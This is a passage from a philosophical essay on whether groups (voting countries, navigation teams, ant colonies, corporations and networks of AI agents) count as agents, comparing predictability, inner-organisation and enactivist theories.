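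The requirement to preserve distinctions is important because, without it, a fixed policy can seem to change. Suppose guards always lock a gate on a red alert and leave it open on an amber one. A model that records both simply as "alert" would show them locking the gate more often in weeks with more red alerts, as if their policy had changed.

### Five countries and a thousand voters

To show how the test could be used, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

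*U* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the world's. Pollution benefits the citizen at first, but its costs rise faster than its benefits, and everybody suffers from the world total. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. The interventions reduce *a*, as a tax or a campaign might do.

The simpler model replaces each country with one agent whose utility has the same form but its own values of *A*, *B* and *D*. A neural network learned from 1,000 sample interventions how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers then used the model to predict each country's pollution after 500 new interventions. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicts the pre-intervention pollution level, averaged over draws for the random dictator.

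| Voting rule | How the country decides | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country maximises total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting | The country adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The errors are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries. The model improves on the baseline by 95.0% for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule and 88.6% for median voting, but it does 9.3% worse for the random dictator.

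The first of these results was guaranteed, apart from the small error in learning. A sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each individual function, so a country that maximises the sum behaves exactly like one agent of the assumed kind. Median voting is not guaranteed to produce such behaviour, so its low error is more informative.

Jørgensen and colleagues take the poor result for the random dictator as a sign that the translation for this rule is hard to learn. Chance probably contributes too, because the interventions don't reveal who will be the dictator. Once chosen, the dictator pursues her goals as consistently as anyone, and so does her country. But the country has no set of goals that lasts from one draw to the next.

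The successful results are less impressive than they look. In the simpler model, a country's pollution is

*q* = *α*/2 − *δQ*,

where *α* is *A*/*B* and *δ* is *D*/*B*. The researchers estimated *δ* separately and let the network choose *α*. But whatever the five countries do, we can make their behaviour fit by setting *α* = 2(*q* + *δQ*) for each of them. A sufficiently flexible translation could therefore fit any voting rule that gives a definite result for every intervention. The new interventions test mainly whether the network can learn that translation, and only to a lesser extent whether the countries have goals. A more demanding test would let each country's goals depend only on its own citizens and check how it responds to changes abroad. The network had access to interventions in all five countries.

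Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realism. They don't claim that agency consists only of rational, goal-directed behaviour. Their models describe situations in which everyone's policy already fits everyone else's, not how agents learn or whether they ever reach such a situation.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Someone had to decide where each country began and ended, which changes to consider and how to translate between the models. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgment about agency depends on choices of this kind, which together form a "reference frame". They consider four commonly proposed requirements for agency:

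- An agent has a boundary. Niels Bohr remarked that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. A company's boundary might likewise include its contractors or exclude them.
- An agent is the source of its actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't. In less obvious cases, the answer can depend on which causes we include in our model.
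- An agent has goals. But we can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as wanting exactly that. We need some further principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.
- An agent adapts. The thermostat that switches the heating on and off adapts if any change in its output counts. It doesn't if only a change in its rule counts, which is the standard Jørgensen and colleagues use for non-trivial agents.

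Abel and colleagues conclude that something is an agent only relative to a reference frame. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof and an exact definition of reference frames to later work.

Some of this dependence on the observer is harmless. If one observer asks about a company's board and another about its whole workforce, they are asking about different things and may both be right. The dependence is more troubling if two observers ask about the same group and can only settle whether it has goals by making an arbitrary choice.

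Dennett answers that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour, even though we can see them only from the intentional stance. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement on Earth from physics alone. They could foresee exactly how a stockbroker would move her fingers to place an order for shares. But they would miss that she could have placed the same order by telephone, by letter or in countless other ways, and that the market would have responded similarly to all of them. Someone who knows what she wants can see this pattern, which exists whether or not anyone looks for it.

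Choosing a frame therefore doesn't let an observer choose the answer. A train's speed also depends on a frame, but once we choose to measure it relative to the platform, the result isn't up to us. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might help us choose between frames. By that standard, describing a rock as an agent with no preferences does badly because it predicts nothing.

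Someone could still ask how much simpler the intentional description must be before the pattern counts as real. In the simulation, the countries' behaviour depends on ten numbers, two for each country, whereas the citizens' preferences involve 3,000. But the network that translates between them has about 260,000 adjustable weights, so the countries look like a simple pattern only if we don't count the network used to find it. The reply from real patterns therefore shows that collective agency can be objective, but also makes it a matter of degree.

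### Why look inside?

Christopher Peacocke has a more direct objection to Dennett. He imagines a human body with no brain, whose nerves receive radio signals from a computer on Mars. The computer makes the body behave like an ordinary person, so we can use the intentional stance to predict its behavior as well as we can predict anyone's. Yet the body seems to be a puppet, and the agent, if there is one, is somewhere else.

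A country with a permanent dictator is a group version of this puppet. Unlike a series of random dictators, one dictator gives the country stable goals. If she always maximises her own utility function, a model that treats the country as a single agent will predict its behaviour perfectly. The country then passes the behavioural test as well as any group could, even though all the thinking happens in one person's head.

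Groups that share all their members raise another problem. Suppose the same four people make up a school's library committee and its garden committee, and they order a book about compost. The order itself may not reveal which committee wanted the book, but the members know, because they made the decision at a meeting of the garden committee. An interpretationist could check the minutes, but minutes seem to be part of a group's inner workings.

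A group has no physical boundary, such as a skull, between its inner workings and its behaviour. One way to draw the line is to count a member's act as the group's outward behaviour only if it involves something outside the group. Selling a product would then count as outward behaviour, while discussion in a board meeting would be internal. Interpretationists need a line like this, because if they count everything that members say and write to one another as behaviour, their theory hardly differs from one based on the group's inner workings.

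Functionalists accept that inner workings matter, because they take a belief to be an internal state with the right causes and effects. The puppet fails this test because its body contains no such states. A group passes only if its members, records and equipment together take in information, store it and use it to guide what the group does.

### A ship's navigation team

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who sailed with the US Navy, described an organisation of this kind in his 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*. When a large ship is close to land, a team has to work out its position every few minutes. One sailor on each side of the ship reads the bearings of landmarks through a telescopic sight and reports them by telephone to a recorder, who writes them in a log. A plotter draws a line on the chart for each bearing. The ship is where the lines cross, and the plotter uses this position to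 predict where it will be next and work out which landmarks the sailors should look for.

Hutchins treats the whole procedure as one computation that passes through people, instruments and paper. Part of the team's memory is in the log and on the chart. The team can also catch errors that no single sighting would reveal. Three bearings rarely cross at one point, but if they form a large triangle, the team knows that something has gone wrong, even if each sailor was confident of his reading.

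He also saw the team respond to an emergency when the ship's gyrocompass failed on the way into harbour. The sailors could then measure bearings only relative to the ship's direction. To convert these to true bearings, the recorder and the plotter had to add the ship's compass heading and two corrections for errors in the magnetic compass. They tried the steps in various orders and made mistakes. Over many attempts, each adapted to the other, and they arrived at an efficient division of the work. Hutchins argues that nobody planned this arrangement and that the team had found it before any member recognised it.

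This study shows that a group can complete a task through an organisation that its members don't fully understand, but it doesn't follow that the group itself thinks. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* distinguishes distributed cognition from cognition at the level of the group. Cognition is distributed whenever several people contribute their knowledge and skills to solving a problem. Group-level cognition would require states that belong to the group and represent the world without getting their meaning from its members.

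### Huebner's distributed minds

Bryce Huebner argues that some groups come close to meeting this demand. In her review of his 2014 book *Macrocognition*, Tollefsen explains that he starts from the intentional stance but wants to know which inner structure makes it work.

He thinks an individual mind is a kind of organisation, made up of many specialised systems that evolution put together haphazardly. Each system handles a narrow range of information without access to most of what the others are doing, and the mind's intelligent behaviour comes from combining their results. Each system consists of simpler ones, down to parts as simple as on/off switches. If mindless parts arranged this way make a mind, a similar arrangement of people and equipment might make one too.

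Huebner rules out three kinds of group:

- Groups that carry out the goals of a few powerful people. The other members are then only tools, and the information the group produces is for those in charge. This excludes the permanent dictatorship.
- Groups whose complex behaviour results from simple rules that each member follows. Termites build elaborate nests this way, and we don't need to suppose that the colony has a plan.
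- Groups that merely combine their members' attitudes into an attitude of the same kind, without any more sophisticated processing than the members do themselves.

His example of the third kind is the stock market. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, traders quickly sold shares in four companies that had helped to build and launch it. Three of these stocks steadied somewhat during the day, but Morton Thiokol's kept falling. The writer James Surowiecki said the market had judged Thiokol responsible. Huebner thinks the traders' own judgments explain everything.

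On Huebner's account, to have a mind, a group must divide its work among parts that each handle a particular task. The parts must be connected so that their results can be combined into more complex representations. They must also communicate in a limited shared code, which he calls a "trading language", so that each can use another's results without repeating its work. The navigation team seems to meet these conditions to some extent. The plotter needs only a name and a number for each landmark, and he can draw the line without knowing how the sailor took the bearing.

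Huebner expects few groups to meet his conditions fully, but he thinks minds come in degrees. He counts a honeybee colony as a minimal mind. Its representations are tied to its immediate surroundings, and they both describe and direct. A bee's dance, for example, indicates where the flowers are and sends other bees there. Teams that investigate crime scenes come closer to a full mind, because specialists produce separate findings that the team combines into a story of what happened. Large groups of experimental physicists may come closer still, because they can misrepresent the world and have procedures for preventing such errors.

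Tollefsen replies that Huebner gives up on the intentional stance too soon. She says that attributing to a lectern a desire to stay put isn't a proper use of the stance, just as swinging a golf club isn't a game of golf. When we interpret people, we try to understand them over time and hold them responsible for what they say. Tollefsen expects that if an investigator tried to interpret a group this way, for instance to establish its legal guilt, the attempt would eventually fail if the group had no unified perspective. This makes interpretation a much better test of agency than simple prediction. But the investigator would read memos and question employees, so this better test also depends more on the group's inner workings.

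### Who does the representing?

In *Against Group Cognitive States*, Rupert accepts that we should look at how a group works, but he thinks that when we look, we find only individuals' thoughts. He holds that a group has mental states only if those states help to cause and explain something. Suppose Microsoft intends to develop an operating system and hires a programmer called Sally. The members of the hiring committee voted for her, someone in human resources sent her the offer, and someone else arranged her pay. If their thoughts and actions explain how Sally got her job, there is nothing left for an intention of Microsoft's to cause or explain.

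He gives a similar account of animals looking for food. If 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, about 80% of the animals will often go to the first, so the group seems to have solved a problem. But this doesn't require a group mind. Each great tit divides its visits between the sites in proportion to the food it has found at each, and if a hundred of them do so, the group will spread out to match the food.

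The psychologists Robert Goldstone and Todd Gureckis object that the same reasoning would rule out individual minds, since the activity of neurons could in principle explain everything that people do. Rupert replies that each of us has some direct evidence of our own mental states, but nobody has such evidence of a group's. More importantly, he argues, neurons don't have beliefs, so psychology introduces a new kind of state to capture patterns that are awkward to describe in terms of neurons. Group beliefs would be more states of a kind we already accept, and he thinks we should add them only if individuals' beliefs can't explain what groups do.

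Rupert argues that typical groups are structured too differently from individual minds for structure alone to show that they have mental states, whether or not those states would explain anything extra. When a person warns the police by flipping a light switch, the chain of actions ends in a fairly automatic movement of her arm, whereas a group's chain usually ends with another person who has a whole decision-making system of her own. He allows that an automated factory might be an exception. He doesn't claim that every mind must work like a human one, only that an argument from similarity fails if the similarity is missing.

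Rupert's view oddly implies that a group can become a better candidate for a mind because its members have become less intelligent. Suppose we replaced each member of the navigation team with a simple machine that does the same job and passes on the same numbers. The team's organisation would stay the same, but there would be no individual thoughts to explain how the team finds its position, so his objection to ascribing thoughts to the team would disappear. Rupert can accept this, since his argument is about which states we need for an explanation, but functionalists who think that only organisation matters will find it harder.

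### What evidence would separate them

Showing that organisation affects a group's performance wouldn't distinguish the two theories. Rupert agrees that people respond to one another and use charts, logs and written rules, but he describes these things as non-mental. Replacing the team's members while keeping their jobs wouldn't distinguish the theories either. New sailors who learn the same jobs will have the same relevant knowledge, so both theories predict that the team will carry on as before.

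A better test would compare two ways of predicting how many different teams will respond to a new problem, such as a failed compass. Researchers could base one set of predictions on measurements of what each member knows and how each member works, and the other on how information moves through each team, what the team stores and where it checks for errors. If the predictions from individuals were as accurate and as general as the predictions from the team's organization, Rupert's explanation would be sufficient. Huebner's explanation would have an advantage if teams whose members worked in very different ways still forgot, misread and corrected information in the same ways, and if predictions from individuals had to be rebuilt for each team.

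The most telling case would be a team that acted on a false picture of the world that none of its members believed, then corrected it through its own procedures. The group's representation could then explain actions that its members' beliefs do not. A committee can also adopt a view that none of its members holds, but the team's picture would result from specialised work that no member could do alone.

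Even so, the evidence might not settle whether a well-organised set of thinkers is itself a thinker. In *Empirical Arguments for Group Minds*, Rupert (2011) reviews arguments that appeal to effects no individual intended, and others that appeal to similarities between groups and individual minds. He finds that much depends on what makes a process cognitive, and he reaches no firm conclusion about that. Two researchers could agree on every prediction about the navigation team and still disagree about whether the team itself thinks.

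### The five test cases

The table compares the predictability theory's answers with those of Huebner's version of the inner-organisation theory. On present evidence, Rupert would deny that there is a group agent in any of the four human and animal cases.

| Case | Does it behave like an agent? | Does it have the right inner organisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Two people walking together | Sometimes, depending on how they reason | No |
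| A three-member voting committee | Yes, if its decisions stay consistent | No |
| An ant colony | Partly | At most to a small degree |
| A corporation | Often | Some may, to a degree |
| A network of AI agents | Depends on the network | Depends on the network |

When two people take an ordinary walk to the park, we can predict that they will get there by treating the pair as an agent, but we can predict this equally well by treating each walker as wanting to get there. The pair has no specialised parts whose results it needs to combine.

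A committee that votes separately on connected questions can contradict itself, and the intentional stance then gives no clear prediction of what it will do. A committee that derives its conclusions from its votes on the premises is much easier to interpret. Huebner would still deny that this committee is an agent, because any one member could combine the members' judgments in the same way.

We can often predict that an ant colony will move to a good nest by assuming that it wants one. But the result of Jørgensen and colleagues implies that the colony isn't a non-trivial agent if each ant follows fixed rules and the model preserves all the information the ants act on. A modeller who includes natural selection might conclude otherwise, because the rules then change with circumstances. Huebner's answer depends on whether the colony is more like termites building a nest or honeybees sharing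 information about food.

The two theories differ most clearly on corporations. If an owner runs a firm alone, the firm may be highly predictable, but Huebner's first prohibition excludes it. A firm that divides work among specialists and combines their results is a better candidate on his theory, even if rivalry between departments makes it harder to predict.

For networks of AI agents, the answer will depend on the goals the programs pursue and how they share and combine information. Jørgensen and colleagues outline how to apply their test to such networks, but they simulate only voters and countries.

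## Must an agent be a living, self-maintaining system?

To a functionalist, a navigation team made of machines could be as good a candidate for agency as a team of sailors if it had the same organisation. Enactivists disagree because they think nothing is at stake for a machine when it fails, whereas a living thing must keep acting or die. On their theory, an agent's goals come from this need to keep going, so a group can be an agent only if it has such needs too.

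### From the bacterium up

Enactivism is an approach to cognitive science that starts from the living body, and its theory of agency starts from the single cell. Chemical reactions inside a cell produce its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this circular process autopoiesis, or self-production. In *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment*, Stapleton and Froese (2016) contrast a cell with a tornado, though they admit that the distinction isn't entirely clear-cut. A tornado also keeps itself going for a while, but it seems only to rearrange existing air and dust, whereas a cell makes new parts.

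Varela later described the same pattern without the chemistry. He called a system autonomous if it consists of processes that depend on one another to continue. If process A sustains B, B sustains C, and C sustains A, the three form a closed loop. Enactivists usually add that the loop must be precarious, meaning that each process would run down without the others. This excludes a crystal, which forms through chemical interactions but then doesn't have to do anything to persist. The definition of autonomy doesn't require the processes to be chemical, so a group could in principle be autonomous.

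Self-production isn't enough for agency. A cell floating in a liquid that supplied everything it needed could survive without doing anything, and it would die if the supply ran out. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity as a requirement. Every living system can tolerate some changes and not others, and an adaptive system detects when it is nearing its limits and responds to stay within them. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is adaptive. It moves because of what it needs to stay alive, so enactivists count its movement as an action.

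### Three conditions

Engineers and cognitive scientists have proposed many definitions of an agent, but Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), complain that most of them rely on words such as "perceive", "act" and "goal" without explaining them. They propose three conditions instead:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, whether or not anyone is watching.
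- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings, and doesn't merely undergo it.
- Normativity: the system regulates what it does by norms that come from its own needs, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

They support the individuality condition with the example of a desk, a lamp and a computer, which form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. They also argue that if an agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This regress shows that some agents must mark themselves off, but not that all must, so it doesn't rule out that a club could be an agent whose boundary its members draw.

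Asymmetry is harder to define. It can't mean that the agent supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still acting. A statistical measure of which side influences the other doesn't work either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, and gravity and air resistance dominate both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the diver differs because she changed the conditions of the interaction herself. In their notation, *S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its environment and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they interact:

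d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*), given *Q*

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*), given *Q*

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

The equations for *S* and *E* are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. In the equation for *p*, the system also alters some of the conditions for some period. The diver uses her muscles to go from standing on solid ground to free fall, and after that her motion is mostly due to gravity. An agent doesn't have to be in control all the time, but it must be able to make such changes repeatedly and systematically.

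Even this isn't enough without norms. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they don't serve any goal of hers, so they aren't actions. Planets don't have norms at all, because they can't fail to follow the laws of nature. Barandiaran and colleagues compare several cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
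| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table classifies each interaction, not the creature in general. A person with tremors is still an agent when she makes a cup of tea.

### Flocks, colonies and bodies

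Stapleton and Froese apply these conditions to groups of animals, with flocks as their simplest case. In 1987 Craig Reynolds simulated a flock with three rules: each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' velocity and stays near the centre of the flock. A flock has no skin, but it holds together whether or not anyone observes it, so it may meet the individuality condition. It probably also meets the asymmetry condition, because it moves itself rather than just drifting on the wind.

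Stapleton and Froese don't see how a flock of birds could have norms of its own. Adaptivity requires better and worse conditions that a system can respond to before it breaks down. But a flock exists exactly when the birds follow the three flocking rules, and it can't change those rules to save itself, because it would then no longer be a flock.

This argument depends on how simple the model is. Real birds might fly closer together when a hawk approaches, which would adjust the rules without abandoning them. But if each bird does this for its own safety, the adjustment still serves no need of the flock's own.

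Colonies of ants, bees and termites are better candidates. A colony raises new workers to fill particular roles and uses chemical markers to tell its members from outsiders of the same species. Its food supply and temperature result from what the workers do, and changes in either alter what the workers do next, which keeps both within the range the colony can survive. Guards block intruders at the entrances and may die doing so, much as some white blood cells do in a human body. Stapleton and Froese conclude that a colony arguably meets all three conditions and may be the clearest example of a collective agent.

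Their one reservation is that only behaviour holds the colony together. When it moves to a new nest, each ant generally has to make its own way there, although in *Temnothorax*, a genus often used to study house-hunting, some workers carry others. Even then, the ants don't form a single physical structure, and this is the difference that matters to Stapleton and Froese.

A human body has the opposite problem. If it takes over its cells' agency, it is an agent but not a collective one, because its parts are no longer agents. Each of its trillions of cells produces itself as a bacterium does, but the body tightly controls what its cells do and can even cause some of them to destroy themselves. When cells escape this control and multiply freely, the result may be cancer. Stapleton and Froese also consider the reply that a cell deals only with its immediate surroundings, not with the body as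 a whole, and may still be an agent there even if those surroundings leave it few options.

Stapleton and Froese conclude that agency comes in degrees, and that the degree can vary independently for each condition of agency and for a group and its members. A bacterium sometimes swims and sometimes drifts, and a lizard that plays dead lets a cat move it around until the cat loses interest. Plants seem passive until we see a speeded-up film of them climbing and strangling one another. So we shouldn't judge a system from one moment or one timescale. In their 2016 chapter they are more cautious, and say that on the theory as developed there, something either is an agent or isn't. The two positions are compatible if a system must meet some minimum to be an agent and can exceed it to varying degrees, but Stapleton and Froese don't say where that minimum lies for a group.

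Human societies are on this scale too. A country deals with other countries, has its own norms, and has institutions that outlast their members. Stapleton and Froese are glad that a country falls short of being an organism. Di Paolo had warned against the ideal of living in a superorganism, and they agree that giving the institution more power as an agent would significantly reduce personal liberty. The comparison with cells explains why, since a body is closely integrated largely because its cells can't do as they like. But people can also build lasting institutions from roles they are free to leave, so some kinds of integration reduce liberty less than others.

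### Ants that ignore a decoy

Experiments on house-hunting ants are often cited as evidence that a colony can choose as a single agent does. A rational agent who prefers one option to another shouldn't reverse that preference because a third, worse option appears, but people and other animals often do. For example, a decoy that resembles one of two good options but is slightly worse can make that option seem more attractive.

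Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment in which 26 colonies each chose between two nests with similar overall advantages, and about half chose each nest. The researchers then added decoys, such as a nest that was similar to one of the two but worse because its interior was even brighter. The decoys did not affect the colonies' choices.

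Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, compared how colonies and single ants choose nests. An isolated ant can still tell a better nest from a worse one, so an ant and a colony can be given the same choice. Decoys shifted the preferences of isolated ants, but colonies were less vulnerable to them.

The likely reason is that most ants never compare the nests. A scout who finds a good site leads nestmates there one at a time. Once enough ants have gathered there, the move speeds up and workers start carrying the others. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, used mathematical models and simulations to show that a simple rule can produce such choices: recruit nestmates if a nest is good enough, and otherwise keep searching. Suppose that, of 100 scouts,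 60 would accept nest A if they visited it, 60 would accept nest B and 10 would accept the decoy. Adding the decoy may slow the scouts down, but it doesn't change whether any of them would accept A or B.

The advantage has limits. National Geographic reports that single ants beat colonies when the choice is easy, and *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* describes colonies as immune to this kind of irrationality only in some situations. It can also be unclear whether the colony is making the choice. *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* found that a single worker can make the whole decision if she has timely access to every option. Workers usually lack that access, so each contributes only a small part of the decision.

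These results support the predictability theory more than the enactive one. They show that we can predict a colony's choices well by treating it as having stable preferences, sometimes better than we can predict an ant's, but they don't show that the colony has needs of its own. If consistent choice were a sign of enactive agency, the colony would be a better agent than the ant, but on the enactive theory the ant is the clearer case because its body produces and maintains itself. Slime moulds are also alive, yet their preferences between foods change when researchers offer them more options. Being alive and choosing consistently are therefore different properties that need separate arguments.

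### Two people looking for each other

Colonies last for years and divide their work, but enactivists have also studied interactions between two individuals that last only a few minutes. Froese and two colleagues modelled robots that each had one artificial neuron. Such a neuron can't oscillate by itself. Its activity is a single number whose current value determines whether it rises or falls, so it can't pass through the same value once while rising and again while falling. When the robots interacted, their neurons oscillated and even behaved chaotically. Chaos requires at least three variables. Stapleton and Froese infer that the robots and their surroundings had become one system. That seems right, but two pendulums hanging from the same beam also form one system, and nobody would call them an agent.

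In 2014 Froese, Hiroyuki Iizuka and Takashi Ikegami tested people in a similar way, using perceptual crossing. Two participants sat apart, and each moved an avatar along an invisible line in a virtual space. They felt a touch whenever their avatar overlapped with their partner's avatar, an object that never moved, or a copy that followed the partner's movements exactly but couldn't respond. The researchers told them to help each other meet and to avoid the other objects. Each pair had 15 trials. Participants clicked when they thought they had found their partner, without learning whether they were right, and after the trial they rated how clearly they had experienced the partner's presence.

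The task is difficult because the copy moves just as the partner does. But only the partner can feel the contact and react to it. Two people stay together if both keep turning back to find each other, whereas someone who turns back to the copy is the only one searching.

Stapleton and Froese report that most pairs succeeded in a majority of their trials. Trials in which both people clicked correctly were more common than trials in which only one did, and the two clicks often came within a few seconds of each other, although neither person could detect the other's. Participants were also much more likely to give the highest clarity rating when both had succeeded than when they had succeeded alone. The partner had been there in both cases, so the partner's presence alone can't explain the difference.

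Stapleton and Froese take this as evidence of a shared perspective, in which each person is aware of the other as someone who is aware of them. They don't infer that the pair had its own point of view, because both people kept their individual points of view throughout. On their theory, a collective subject would also need something like a nervous system to monitor and regulate its inner state, which they think would be difficult without physical integration.

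The pair may not have shared a perspective at all. Perhaps some encounters gave both people longer or more regular contact, which would make each of them more likely to click correctly and to report a clear experience, without their experiences being joined in any deeper way. Even if the pair did share a perspective, it wouldn't be an agent under the enactive theory, because the researchers set its task and it didn't need to complete the task to go on existing.

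### Which human groups sustain themselves?

In *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, Lewis-Martin (2022) uses autonomy to decide which human groups are individuals. He asks whether the activities that make up a group sustain one another and would run down if one of them stopped.

The test also separates a group from the things it merely depends on. A plant needs sunlight but does nothing to sustain the sun, so the sun is part of its environment. Likewise, a corporation needs laws that protect private property, but these laws aren't part of the corporation. Machines and software can be part of it if they perform some of its necessary activities. No member has to know or accept what the corporation is for.

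He applies the test to several groups:

- John and Jane agree to paint their house together. If John hurts himself, Jane can carry on without him, so they don't form an autonomous system.
- John and Jane start a house-painting company. He finds the jobs and she does the painting. If either activity stops, the money stops and the other activity soon ends as well. The company may therefore be autonomous, and it could continue with different people in their posts. If Jane took over both jobs, however, there would be only Jane.
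- Strangers on a beach form a human chain to rescue a swimmer. The chain needs each of them to hold on, so it is an autonomous system for as long as it lasts.
- A university teaches and does research. The lecturers need administrators and students, and the administrators and students need lecturers, so the whole is autonomous.

List and Pettit deny that the rescuers are an agent, because they have no single system of beliefs and desires that we could use to predict what they will do next. Lewis-Martin replies that agents don't need beliefs and desires, and that it would be arbitrary to require an agent to last for any particular length of time.

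His reply doesn't make the chain an agent. He uses autonomy only to test for individuality, and he says that a crystal could pass a version of that test without being an agent, because it would fail the other conditions. The chain seems to fail the normativity condition. Its goal of saving the swimmer comes from the rescuers' concern for him, not from anything the chain needs. Once the swimmer is safe, the chain has achieved its goal, and it ceases to exist when the rescuers let go.

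The test is also hard to apply consistently. Lewis-Martin concedes that if someone refuses to join the chain, it is shorter and the job is harder, but it doesn't necessarily collapse. The chain is then rather like the house-painters, since Jane's job is also harder without John. He also counts students as part of a university but customers as outside a business. Yet a business that advertises, gives credit and repairs what it sells does a good deal to keep its customers, and they keep it going in return. The loop of mutual support may therefore extend beyond the organisation we wanted to identify.

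### Is a firm's survival its own goal?

One objection to the enactive account of firms is that they maintain themselves only by analogy. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk 2024) discusses John Mingers's version of this objection. A firm doesn't make its employees the way a cell makes its own parts. Employees can also leave when they like and belong to several groups at once, so it is unclear how they could form the firm's boundary.

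The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by arguing that the parts of a social system are communications, not people. Each communication leads to others, as when an order leads to an invoice and the invoice to a payment. Mingers answers that communications don't produce each other without people, and that Luhmann never properly explains how they arise from what people do. Tomczyk accepts that the problem remains, but concludes that a group can meet the three conditions without being alive, as long as living members do the work of meeting them.

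Lewis-Martin's approach weakens Mingers's objection. If a firm consists of activities, it doesn't have to produce people any more than a cell has to produce atoms. It only has to keep people in the roles that sustain it, which it does by hiring, training and paying them.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the firm's needs. A firm's survival, unlike an organism's, is often a means to someone else's end. If the land under a profitable factory becomes worth more than the business, the owners may close the business and sell the land, and by their standards nothing has gone wrong. The firm "needed" to survive only in the way a car needs petrol, for as long as someone wanted to use it.

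Other organisations fit the enactive theory better. Suppose a charity eliminates the disease it was founded to fight and then looks for another. It now seems to be choosing its purpose in order to survive. A sceptic will reply that the need belongs to the staff, who want to keep their jobs. It would be more plausible that the charity has a need of its own if its rules and commitments kept it going even though most of its staff and donors would rather stop. Whether an organisation has needs of its own is therefore partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between two firms with the same legal form.

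Fred Cummins raises a further problem, which Tomczyk also discusses. The kitten in the table isn't an agent when its mother moves it, because the movement comes from outside. But if we treat mother and kitten as one system, the movement comes from within, and the pair seems to meet all three conditions. The boundary would then depend on the observer, as Abel and colleagues argued. An enactivist can answer that not every boundary encloses a loop of mutual dependence. The kitten depends on its mother to stay alive, but she doesn't depend on the kitten. This answer works for cats but is less helpful for firms, because a firm's suppliers, lenders and customers may depend on it just as it depends on them.

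### Being alive and being an agent

The enactive theory may also confuse whether something is alive with whether it acts. Carol Rovane defines agents by their commitment to being rational, and Lewis-Martin suspects that she mistakes something that accompanies agency in humans for part of what agency is. The same suspicion applies to enactivists. Every agent we are sure of is alive, but it doesn't follow that being alive is what makes it an agent.

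Enactivists differ about how closely agency is tied to life. Barandiaran and colleagues say that agency isn't restricted to living organisms. Stapleton and Froese (2016) say that an artificial system that met the conditions for agency would in a sense be living, even if it were made of unusual materials. But if meeting those conditions is enough to count as living, requiring agents to be living adds nothing to them.

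Some agents also act against their own survival. A hunger striker may die for a cause, yet she is surely an agent while she refuses food. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by saying that norms may belong to self-sustaining psychological or cultural patterns as well as to the body. On this view, the hunger striker might be maintaining her identity as a member of a movement. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, likewise traces agency from the first cells to human autonomy through several levels of organisation. Extending norms beyond the body makes the theory more plausible for people, but it also makes the normativity condition easier to meet, since it is hard to see why a company can't have needs if a political identity can.

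Groups provide a simpler counterexample. Suppose a court appoints a committee to close a bankrupt firm. The committee gathers information, sets priorities, sells the assets and then dissolves itself. It meets List's three conditions as well as any committee could, but it does nothing to stay in existence. Enactivists would have to say that it isn't an agent, or that its goals are really the court's. The second answer assumes that a system's goals can't be its own if they came from elsewhere. But people get many of their ambitions from their parents, and we still regard those ambitions as their own.

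The enactive theory explains better than its rivals why something counts as success or failure for the system itself. An engineer decides what counts as success for a thermostat, but starvation is bad for a bacterium whether or not anyone decides that it is. This is a good account of how goals first appeared in nature, but it doesn't show that every later agent must get its goals the same way.

### The five cases under the enactive theory

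Two people walking together aren't a collective agent on this theory. If Jack goes home, Sue can finish the walk, and neither has to keep walking for the sake of the pair. An ordinary voting committee isn't an agent either. Someone else usually convenes it, gives it questions and replaces its members, and it can stop meeting for a year without having failed at anything. It would come closer to being an agent if it had to win its own funding and recruit its own members to continue.

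The ant colony is the strongest case of the five. It produces its own members, defends its boundary and regulates the conditions it needs, although its members remain physically separate. On the inner-organisation theory, by contrast, the colony had at most a small degree of agency.

A corporation clearly acts on its surroundings, and it may well be an individual in Lewis-Martin's sense. It is less certain whether it acts from its own needs or from those of its owners and staff. Some corporations may act from their own needs while others don't, and long-established ones that nobody controls are more likely to do so than family businesses.

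The three conditions don't exclude a network of AI agents, but the network would have to do more than complete tasks. If people supply its power, set its goals and can shut it down without any loss to the network itself, it has no needs to act on.

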